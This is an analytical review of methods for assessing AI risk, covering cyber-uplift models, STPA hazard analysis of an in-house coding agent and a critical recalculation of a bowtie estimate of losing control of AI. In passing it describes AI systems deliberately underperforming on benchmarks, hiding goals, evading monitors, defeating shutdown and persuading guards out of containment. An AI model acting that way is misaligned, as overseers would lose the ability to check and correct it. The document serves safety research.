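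The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons with superforecasters and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models in place of the experts.

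In the sixth step, a program turns each answer into a distribution. For probabilities the team used Beta distributions, a family of curves that stay between 0 and 1 and can lean toward either end. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they used a stretched version called the PERT distribution, which has a simple mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attacker most likely makes 4 attempts a year but could make as few as 2 or as many as 18, the mean is 6. An analyst who multiplied only the most likely values would use 4 and underestimate the expected harm.

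The distributions then go into a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw uses one expert's answers for every step, because averaging the experts at each step first can understate the overall probability. If one expert gives each of three steps a 90 per cent chance and another gives each 30 per cent, the chances of all three occurring are 73 and 3 per cent, which average 38 per cent. Averaging the experts first would give each step a 60 per cent chance and all three together only 22 per cent.

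The resulting spread describes uncertainty about the average annual harm, but the harm in any particular year could be far from that average. Murray and colleagues say their method therefore probably underestimates the total where a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately. This is a serious gap for high-impact failures. An expected loss of $10 million a year could come from 20 thefts of $500,000 each or from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, and the two would require different preparations.

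### What the nine models found

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench, and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The estimates were significantly higher still for a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Phishing by amateurs showed the largest uplift at the 2025 level, but AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors in the formula explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, although attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The team also modelled ransomware attacks on small and large companies separately to find out whether AI would let criminals move up to bigger victims, and found no clear sign that it would.

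In the two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts explained that an unreliable tool could mislead a skilled attacker. But part of the reduction came from the arithmetic, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the PERT example, narrowing the range from 2–18 to 3–5 lowers the mean number of attempts by a third, from 6 to 4, even if the most likely value is still 4.

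The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. Their stronger argument for publishing them is that other people can test them. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage stays flat, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" uplift could fit almost any outcome. One of their ransomware models, for instance, predicts that attacks per group will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to see the rise. Even if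 they saw it, it would be hard to prove that AI had caused it, because AI models and criminal methods are both changing quickly.

All nine models also depend on benchmark scores, which may be too low because the testers did not bring out the AI model's full abilities or because the AI model deliberately underperformed. Every estimate would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if they included it. The misleading summary in the server example was a similar shared fault, but here the fault is in the assessor's evidence.

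### Why loss of control has no baseline

Criminals robbed companies through their computers long before language models existed, so an analyst can estimate AI's effect as a multiple of a known amount of crime. Loss of control of an AI system cannot happen without AI, so its baseline is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline but still expect their method to extend to loss of control, because such a scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. An analyst could probably draw the diagram, but estimating the values to put in it would be harder.

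A baseline also keeps experts' estimates closer together. If one expert thinks AI will double a known loss of $10 million and another thinks AI will multiply it by five, their estimates are $20 million and $50 million. Without a known loss, they must estimate the probability of the event itself. When people did that with Carlsmith's premises, their overall estimates ranged from 0.2 to 69 per cent, a factor of almost 350.

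The terms of the formula also become harder to separate. The SaferAI team estimates the number of attackers independently of their chance of success, though it concedes that better odds would probably attract more attackers. This simplification is tolerable for criminals. But if an AI system could choose when to attack, perhaps with thousands of copies acting together, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success would all depend on the same calculation by the AI. Multiplying separate estimates would then be hard to justify.

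One substitute for a baseline is the record of earlier AI systems. Suppose last year's agent exceeded its permissions in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Experts could estimate how that rate would differ for a more capable successor. This would give the first step of the path some basis in fact, but not the later steps, because no AI system has permanently escaped human control.

Jackson and colleagues add that analysts of loss of control have no shared catalogue of steps comparable to MITRE's. They also warn that as attackers use AI more routinely, it will become harder to establish a baseline for what cyber attacks would achieve without it.

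### A network in place of a chain

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the decision a risk estimate is meant to inform. Many AI companies have published thresholds at which they consider a model's hacking abilities dangerous, but most are qualitative. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Magic, a smaller developer, is unusual in giving a number: a tenfold drop in the cost to an expert of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds expressed as probabilities, which they propose to calculate with a Bayesian network.

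In a Bayesian network, as in MTAIR's map, arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. SaferAI's nine models are technically Bayesian networks, but simple ones that yield little besides the overall chance of a successful attack. Jackson and colleagues have in mind a network that represents the wider system, including its defenses, and uses evidence about one part to update the estimates for the rest.

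Suppose an AI model has a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being very good at imitating people's writing, and that this ability affects two steps of a fraud.

| | If good at imitation | If not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message convinces its reader | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| The message gets past the filter | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Both | 56% | 2% | 18% |

Multiplying the two overall figures gives 11 per cent, which is too low because both steps depend on the same ability. The network gives the correct figure, 18 per cent. If a test message convinces its reader, the chance that the model is good at imitation rises from 30 to 63 per cent, and the chance of getting past the filter rises from 28 to 48 per cent, although nobody has tested the filter. Murray and colleagues say that their simpler networks cannot support this kind of inference. Those networks do capture some of the dependence,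 since the same benchmark scores inform many of the steps.

Jackson and colleagues demonstrate their approach on phishing. They divide AI's effect into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and they also consider the countermeasures AI makes possible. They do not propose a definitive threshold.

The extra realism requires many more probabilities. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no variables needs a table of 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Somebody has to supply these numbers, and SaferAI's experts needed weeks or months to provide 50 sets of estimates for one much simpler model.

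Feedback is a more fundamental difficulty, because the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop. Better frauds lead companies to improve their filters, and better filters lead criminals to change their frauds, so calculating how good the filters are would first require calculating how good the frauds are, and vice versa. An analyst can break the loop by giving every variable a separate copy for each period, so that January's frauds affect February's filters, which affect March's frauds. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues call this feasible but warn that it adds many parameters and increases uncertainty.

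The same loop would appear in a model of loss of control if an AI system learned to avoid its monitor and the developers kept changing the monitor in response. A network without the loop would keep using a failure rate measured before either side adapted.

### Guarantees for some outcomes, probabilities for the rest

Touzet and colleagues, who also work mostly at SaferAI, recommend that risk assessment for advanced AI combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They found this combination in all five fields they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Their review of engineering methods also covers some that trace unsafe interactions instead of component failures.

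A firm guarantee, which engineers call deterministic, requires the system to remain safe in a specified situation, however improbable. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling has to cope with the rupture of a large pipe, even though Rasmussen's team found that such ruptures added little to the total risk. A probabilistic requirement limits how often something may happen. Murray and colleagues note that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

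In the invented server example, a company might demand a guarantee that the agent cannot delete the backup but accept a small probability that it destroys the live database. An engineer could verify the guarantee by checking which machines the agent can reach, without understanding the AI model. But this check would cover only direct access, and the agent might still persuade an employee to delete the backup.

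Guaranteeing that the agent would never try to do so is much harder, because developers have no blueprint of the AI model's internal logic to check. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provably safe parts and into internal mechanisms that people can understand.

Their proposal is attractive because Touzet and colleagues want guarantees for the outcomes whose probabilities are least trustworthy, such as permanent loss of control, which have no baseline. But the guarantees do not exist yet. Until they do, a regulator has to either refuse approval to any AI system that might be capable of causing such an outcome or rely on the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

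## Hazard analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company

AI companies let their own models write software, so a model may be able to change the company's code, its infrastructure and perhaps the systems that train and test its successors. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, consider the risk of losing control especially acute here. They looked for ways control could be lost but did not estimate how likely each was.

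They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This includes cases where a shutdown works but comes an hour too late. It can also include a temporary lapse, which Stix and colleagues might class as only a deviation.

Carlucci and colleagues invented the company in the study, basing it on the published safety frameworks and risk reports of developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on the laws that apply to them. The company logs and monitors its agents, restricts what at least some of them can run, and normally has a person review their code before it enters the shared codebase. The analysis covers what could still go wrong despite these safeguards.

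### The case against fault trees

Carlucci and colleagues considered and rejected fault trees, event trees and bowties, mainly because they trace harm to the failure of individual parts. Harm can also come from parts that work as designed but interact badly. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The engineers had also set the software to start early to spread out the processor's work. The software took the false signal for a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed.

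A fault tree could represent this accident. Under "engines stop too early", an analyst could write "software mistakes unfolding legs for a landing", just as the misleading summary went into the tree for the server agent. But an analyst who goes through a list of parts and considers how each might break will probably never think of that cause. The objection is therefore stronger against the usual way of searching for causes than against the diagram itself.

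Carlucci and colleagues' second reason is that these methods assume a clear triggering event. If reviewers check an agent's work a little less carefully each month, there may be no particular day on which the company loses control. This is a serious problem for event trees and bowties but a smaller one for fault trees, which start from the outcome.

They also rejected quantified models like SaferAI's, because the baseline and catalogue of steps are missing and there are no mature tests of whether an AI system is inclined to misbehave. These are good reasons to leave the numbers out of a tree, as Barrett and Baum did, but they don't rule out drawing the tree.

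Instead they used three methods designed for harm that arises from interactions, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They wrote the method's handbook, so independent tests deserve more weight. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The analysts behind the system's existing fault-tree model had listed 40 ways for 27 components to fail, along with four operator errors. STPA found all of them and described the human errors in more detail, but Koivisto saw little benefit for the added time.

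That result may not carry over to a coding agent. The cooling system is simple, with a pump and hand-operated valves, so much of its risk comes from single parts failing. Software that makes its own decisions has more interactions for an analysis to find. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons of methods for autonomous ships, both of which concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. It also cites several studies that recommend combining STPA with older methods.

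### Following one hazard through STPA

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a mental or programmed model of the process, which can be wrong.

The analyst first lists the losses that would be unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues listed six for the company, including lost revenue and a damaged reputation, but focused on two of them, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They treated harm to society as a separate, higher-level problem.

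The study then lists eight hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. The fourth, H-4, is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the AI model in use. This can happen without anything breaking, for example if the company installs a more capable model and keeps the old safeguards.

The third step is to draw the control structure. Here it has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The safety team can shut down the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can give the agent instructions, change its permissions and shut it down. Both control the agent, which is also a controller because it writes code and runs commands.

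The analyst then considers the four ways each order, or control action, could be unsafe. The table applies them to the safety team's power to shut down the agent.

| How an order can be unsafe | The safety team's shutdown order |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent keeps producing harmful output |
| Somebody gives it when they shouldn't | The team shuts down an agent that is working normally |
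| It comes too early or too late | The team shuts down the agent after the harmful output |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | No case listed |

Carlucci and colleagues found 22 ways in which the three controllers' seven control actions could be unsafe. A needless shutdown counts as unsafe partly because people may then hesitate to give or obey the next shutdown order.

Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a correct one might have no effect. The controller may have good information but decide badly, or the information may be late or wrong. A correct action may not reach the process, or the process may not respond as expected. For the late shutdown, Carlucci and colleagues highlight two scenarios. In one, the safety team sees the need to act but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning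 reaches the team late.

In an invented example, a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the safety team, which needs another 15 to approve a shutdown. If the old model took two hours to finish a large code change, the team had more than an hour to spare. A new model that takes 20 minutes will finish before anyone reads the warning. The monitor and the team perform exactly as before, so their records would show no failure.

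A company may also have a reason to delay stopping an agent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had already applied the method to an AI research agent that might leak a company's secrets. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but let the agent continue because the company wants to finish an important project. They tell themselves that extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The security staff need the power to stop the project, since better detection would not help when staff already know about the attempt.

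The analyst turns each hazard into requirements by reversing it. For H-4, the company must keep its safeguards strong enough for the model's actual abilities. If they fall behind, it must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If harm has occurred, it must stop the model, review what it did, and keep it stopped until the safeguards pass a new check. These rules are sensible, but the company can follow them only if it knows what the model can do. STPA shows that the company needs this information but doesn't provide it, so the company still has to test the model.

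### From 250 scenarios to about 30

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions, or roughly 11 for each. They report that the scenarios were independently verified, but found them far too specific for such a simple control structure. So they had a separate instance of the language model sort them into general types, such as overconfidence in the agent or confusion about who is responsible. They give the final number as about 30, although their table lists 35.

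The reduction makes the results readable, but it also makes the number of scenarios a poor measure of how dangerous the company is. Koivisto noticed the same thing at Loviisa, where the total depended heavily on how willing the analyst was to merge similar causes.

Merging can also lose connections. One type in the table describes an order that is delayed because it has to pass through another controller. The table links this type to shutdown orders that never come but not to ones that come too late, so a company that looked up only the causes of late shutdowns would miss it.

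Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that using language models can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. Their seventh hazard, an AI system influencing the criteria for judging its safety, is a reason for caution about this method. A company would create that hazard if it asked its own model to list the model's possible failures.

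### Jobs that nobody publicly holds

The first companion method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), starts from a description of how an organization is supposed to work. No AI company publishes a complete one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own from company documents and laws. For each control action, they recorded who takes it, what it affects and how that person or team learns the result. They left blank any detail they could not find in the sources and counted each gap as a finding.

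They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents described technical controls in some detail but often left out who was responsible for the policies behind them. Four important jobs had no named holder:

- maintaining the rules on what the AI model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI
- pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls
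- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also did not name anyone responsible for updating the policies that the access controls, command restrictions and automated tests enforce. This matters for H-4 because a safeguard can perfectly enforce a policy written for a less capable version of the model.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can expand a model's use before a full audit, while nobody has the matching power to reduce it. This is overstated, because the same executive is listed in their table as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making scaling decisions. The narrower gap is that no source names the person who can pause a model already in use.

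A company may have assigned a job without naming anyone in its public documents, as Carlucci and colleagues accept. Combining several companies' documents into one invented company can also hide gaps. If one company names the person responsible for a safeguard and another names nobody, the invented company may appear to have the job covered.

### How ordinary work weakens safeguards

STPA and STECA examine how control is supposed to work. The second companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how small variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm. The analyst maps the activities that depend on one another and considers what would happen if several were done slightly worse than usual at the same time, but each still acceptably.

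Carlucci and colleagues mapped six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing that code, monitoring the agent and setting policy. Their main finding is that policy affects the other five, so safeguards that look separate can weaken together. Staff might grant a few more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agent produces more code. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but all come from the same pressure to save time.

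Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer, a monitor and a reviewer each miss one harmful change in 100, independently of one another. One harmful change in a million gets past all three. If each begins to miss two in 100, eight in a million get through. If the agent also submits three times as many changes and the same proportion are harmful, the company should expect 24 times as many harmful changes to get through as before. The decline in any one person's record would be small enough to overlook. This differs from the problem of the shared summary in the server example because the safeguards here still fail independently, even though their decline has a common cause.

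The FRAM analysis also found a sudden form of H-4. When the company replaces the agent's model, the agent's behavior can change at once, while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. Two other findings concern independence. As the agent writes more of the code and tests, its own work becomes part of the standard by which people judge its later work. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so even a careful reviewer may check only whether the code fits the explanation.

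Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's existing controls and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. That makes the remaining four more credible, but nobody has yet confirmed that they occur. FRAM is meant for observing people at work, and public documents describe only how companies say the work happens. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it leaves out an AI system that deliberately works against its safeguards, much as Rasmussen's team left out sabotage.

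With all three methods, the researchers found reasons why safeguards might fall behind the model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers applied all three to largely the same documents.

### Deciding what to fix first

This kind of analysis mainly answers the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions about risk, which is what can happen. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities and do not rank their findings, because no public data exist on how often these problems occur. They argue that any numbers would give a false impression of precision. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe.

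That is honest, but a manager with 35 types of scenario still has to choose among them. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of a radiotherapy system, ranked scenarios by how much they interested the hospital department, based on recent experience and apparent gaps in its safeguards. The paper acknowledged that the ranking was subjective and would not apply elsewhere.

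The lack of probabilities matters least for improvements that take little effort. A company can justify naming someone who can pause a model even if it doesn't know how often it will need to. But slowing every agent to a speed that its overseers can follow could greatly reduce how much work the agents do, so the company would want to know how much danger that would remove.

Another analyst might also produce a different list. Carlucci and colleagues say so, and regard it as a normal feature of these methods, whose purpose is to make judgements open to inspection. For example, their table connects the safety team's late shutdown to H-4 and two other hazards, but not to H-6, which is that the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. H-6 seems to describe a late shutdown even better than H-4 does.

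Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, measured this kind of disagreement with 30 expert analysts. One of the three methods they tested was STAMP-CAST, which is closely related to STPA but is used to investigate past accidents. Agreement between analysts was higher with STAMP-CAST than with the other two methods, but the correlations for all three were only weak to moderate. Predicting accidents probably leaves even more room for disagreement, because the analysts have no known accident to explain. A company would do well to have two teams work separately and then compare their diagrams.

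It is also unclear how far STPA can extend beyond today's coding agents. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to build a general list of causes of loss of control in simple control systems. (Steve Barrett, the lead author, is not the Barrett who helped draw the 2017 fault tree.) They had not yet fully dealt with groups of AI agents, self-improving AI, or systems in which nobody is clearly in charge. An analyst can hardly draw a control structure for that last kind of system, because nobody can identify its controllers. They call it an open question whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

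For present systems, the most useful next step would be to try STPA inside a real company. Mylius proposes that one or two people take a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, compare the resulting hazards with those the company has already found, and record how long the work takes. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial was about service reliability, so it doesn't show that STPA would prevent a loss of control. The comparison with the company's existing list would be the most informative part of the proposed trial. If STPA found only hazards the company already knew about, the result would be much the same as at Loviisa.

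## A 2026 estimate of loss of control, recalculated

Carlucci and colleagues thought that putting numbers on loss of control would give a false impression of precision, but other researchers have done so. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) puts the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. The paper appeared on Preprints.org in June 2026 without peer review. In its article *Preprints in the Age of AI*, the site describes its screening of submissions as basic and focused mainly on publication ethics.

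A similar estimate is due to reach a wider public in spring 2027 in Leiss and Smith's book *Treacherous Tech*, which calls for an indefinite global pause on the most advanced AI. The book's *About the Authors* page credits Michael G. Tyshenko with a chapter that uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the same probability by the same year.

The preprint lists its inputs in a table, with notes on where the figures came from and a range for every probability, though not for the severity ratings. It also states its main assumptions, so anyone with a spreadsheet can check the 12.8 per cent. Unless credited to the preprint, the calculations below are new and use only the figures in that table.

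### From six threats to one number

The model is a bowtie with loss of control in the middle. Six threats are on the left, each with two or three barriers. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds the six results.

| Threat | Probability | Chance that each barrier fails | Loss of control by this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself in a runaway process | 15% | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
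| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, computing limits 40% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | Oversight procedures 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its shutdown mechanisms | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, kill switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.2% |
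| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 12.4 per cent. The published figure of 12.8 per cent is slightly higher because the authors gave each input a triangular distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For four of the six threats, the highest value is further from the most likely one than the lowest is. Averaging over the ranges therefore raises the total to about 12.9 per cent, so the published figure is a fair result of the authors' method.

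Adding the six paths assumes that they almost never overlap. That is hard to believe, because an AI that was rapidly improving itself might well gather resources and hide its goals at the same time. If the paths overlapped completely, the total would equal the largest path, 2.7 per cent.

Another difficulty is that the fourth threat, "irreversible value lock-in", is almost the same event as one shown on the right of the bowtie as a consequence of losing control. If an AI's values have become impossible to correct, people have already lost an important part of their control over it, and a barrier that acts afterwards is too late to prevent that loss.

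### Why the interval is so narrow

The left side of the model has 23 uncertain inputs, six for the threats and 17 for the barriers. In each of 1,000 runs, the computer drew a separate value for each input. Some values were high and others low, so they largely canceled out. The result for a single path typically varies by about 20 per cent around its average, but the total for all six paths varies by only about 9 per cent. All 23 inputs would be above their medians in only about one run in 8 million.

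The total is 4.3 per cent if every input is at its lowest value and 30.1 per cent if every input is at its highest. These are extreme cases, but the inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction. The authors took most of them from the same few reports and used their own judgement to convert them into probabilities. If that judgement was too optimistic about one barrier, it was probably too optimistic about others.

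Alignment techniques, methods of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, are a barrier on three of the paths and have the same range on each. When the three values are drawn independently, the techniques can work well against runaway self-improvement and badly against deception in the same simulated future. That may sometimes happen, but if it is uncertain whether the techniques will work at all, the three values should be positively correlated.

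The authors' own sensitivity test illustrates the problem. When they moved the six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges together and left the barriers alone, the total fell to 8.2 per cent. At the top of the ranges, it rose to 17.9 per cent. That spread is about three times as wide as the 90 per cent interval, although it allows for no uncertainty at all about the barriers. (Even with independent draws, the ranges in the table should give an interval of roughly 11 to 15 per cent, a little wider than the published one.)

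The authors nevertheless take the narrow interval as a sign of consistency and robustness. They contrast it with the range of 10 to 80 per cent given by Gladstone AI, a company that assessed AI risks for the US State Department, and suggest that their model constrains the answer more than some experts' opinions do. But the simulation contains no information about AI beyond expert opinion. It narrows the range by assuming that errors in the inputs are unrelated.

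### When the barriers fail together

The failure rates are uncertain, but even if every rate in the table were exactly right, the total would still depend on whether the barriers failed in the same cases.

In 100 hypothetical cases of runaway self-improvement, containment fails in 60, alignment techniques in 45 and computing limits in 40. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail in about 11 cases (0.60 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.108). But the 40 cases that get past the computing limits might be the hardest to stop, and get past the other two barriers as well. All three would then fail in 40 cases, which is the maximum because computing limits stop the other 60.

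The failures could also fall in different cases. There are 145 failures in total, and 100 cases have room for 200 without any case getting past all three barriers. So the number of complete failures could be zero. In general, if three barriers fail with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that all of them fail lies between these limits:

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all three fail) ≤ min(a, b, c)

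The upper limit is the failure probability of the most reliable barrier. Using this limit on every path raises the estimate for the first path from 1.6 to 6.0 per cent and the total from 12.4 to 37.7 per cent. The lower limit is zero on every path, including the last, which has only two barriers.

| What varies | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|
| All inputs, drawn independently (published 90% interval) | 11.3–14.4% |
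| The six threat probabilities, moved together | 8.2–17.9% |
| All inputs, moved together | 4.3–30.1% |
| Dependence between barriers, with every input fixed | 0–37.7% |

The first row is a 90 per cent interval, while the others run from one extreme to the other, so the last row doesn't mean that 1 per cent and 35 per cent are equally believable. The total would be close to zero only if each barrier caught what the others miss. Designers can aim for that by choosing barriers that work in different ways. But an AI able to deceive its monitors might also talk its way out of containment. An AI that can defeat several barriers is the main risk such a model should cover, and that kind of dependence between barriers raises the total.

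A small amount of dependence between the barriers is enough to raise the total above the top of the published interval. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the barriers fail independently and a 10 per cent chance that they fail together as often as the limits allow. Each barrier's own failure rate stays the same, but the total becomes 0.9 × 12.4 + 0.1 × 37.7, or 15.0 per cent.

The paper states its assumption of independence and warns that correlated failures could make the risk higher. Its results lean slightly toward high values because the simulation multiplies uncertain numbers and the threats have uneven ranges. The paper suggests that the lean reflects the possibility of correlated failures, but it can't, because the simulation contained none.

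### Where the inputs came from

The 60 per cent failure rate for containment rests partly on the "AI box" experiments, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a person playing its guard into letting him out. He succeeded many times but not every time. According to the table's note, no source gives the range of 50 to 70 per cent, and the authors inferred it. A few conversations between people may show that a guard can be persuaded, but they give little reason to choose 60 per cent rather than 20 or 95 per cent as the failure rate of a technical barrier around a future AI.

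The 18 per cent for power-seeking has a different weakness, in that the authors don't show how they calculated it. According to their note, a survey by the research group AI Impacts found a median 5 per cent risk of extinction, and this "implies" about 18 per cent for power-seeking as a path to it. They may have raised the figure, reasonably, because survey respondents had already allowed for some safeguards, whereas the model needs the probability before any safeguards act.

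The notes use Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the difficulty of alignment three times on the path for hidden goals: for the threat, for training to accept correction, and for alignment techniques. The simulation treats these three values as independent, but if Carlsmith was too optimistic, all three are probably too low.

The authors find it reassuring that their total agrees with published estimates, including Carlsmith's and the philosopher Toby Ord's. But they used the same sources to choose their inputs, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. The estimates also refer to different events. Ord's 1 in 10 and Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 per cent are for existential catastrophe, while the bowtie's 12.8 per cent is for loss of control, which the authors say may do only moderate harm. The bowtie's nearest equivalent to Carlsmith's catastrophe is the consequence covering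 human marginalization, disempowerment and extinction. The probability that all three barriers to that consequence fail after a loss of control is 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 23 per cent. The chance of that consequence by 2070 is therefore about 3 per cent, less than a third of Carlsmith's figure.

### A severity score that runs off its scale

On the right side of the bowtie, the authors rated the severity of six consequences out of 10 and gave each consequence its own two or three barriers.

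| Consequence | Severity | Chance that all its barriers fail | Severity × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 8 | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% | 1.9 |
| Shortages of resources | 8 | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39.0% | 3.5 |
| Marginalization, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 22.8% | 2.3 |
| Global cascade of failures | 10 | 27.5% | 2.8 |

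The abstract gives an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10, "conditional on the top event", meaning once people have lost control. But the conditional sum, which is the total of the last column, is about 14. It exceeds 10 because the formula adds the ratings of consequences that can happen together.

The formula in the methods section also multiplies this sum by the probability of losing control. That gives 14.06 × 0.128, or 1.80, which is close to the published score of 1.85. The published score therefore seems to be an average over all futures, including the 87 per cent in which people keep control and the severity counts as zero. But the published ranges don't completely fit this explanation. Multiplying the probability of losing control by another uncertain number should have made the relative spread wider, yet the range for severity is about 6 per cent either side of its median, compared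 with about 12 per cent for the probability.

The mistake matters because the authors conclude from the score that barriers would keep average outcomes "in the low-to-moderate range" even after a loss of control. Their own table suggests a higher average. One way to calculate it on the 10-point scale is to rate each future by its worst consequence, or as zero if none happens. If the consequences are independent, the average severity after a loss of control is then about 7.9, and there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the two consequences rated 10 will happen.

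### Which barrier to improve first

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped relying on the overall risk figure in Rasmussen's study, it still let its staff use models like the study's to rank accident sequences and compare designs. The bowtie's total is also unreliable, but the model might still help a funder choose between safety measures. To test this, the table below shows how much the chance of losing control falls when the failure rate is halved for one group of barriers at a time, wherever that group appears. It gives results first for independent barriers and then for full dependence, where all the barriers on a path fail together as often as their failure rates allow.

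| Failure rate halved | Reduction if barriers are independent (percentage points) | Reduction under full dependence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Computing limits | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| International governance | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Monitoring | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Access control | 1.2 | 2.3 |

In both columns, alignment techniques and computing limits are nearly level at the top, and governance ranks above shutdown mechanisms. These four groups keep the same order even though the total risk triples between the columns. Under full dependence, monitoring overtakes governance, and access control overtakes shutdown mechanisms.

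They change because, under full dependence, only the most reliable barrier on each path matters. On the shutdown path that barrier is computing limits, which already keep the chance of complete failure to 40 per cent. Halving the failure rates of the hardware failsafe and the kill switches lowers the better of the two to 30 per cent, so the path's chance of failure falls by only a quarter. Halving the failure rate of monitoring makes it the most reliable barrier on both of its paths and cuts each path's chance of failure by almost half.

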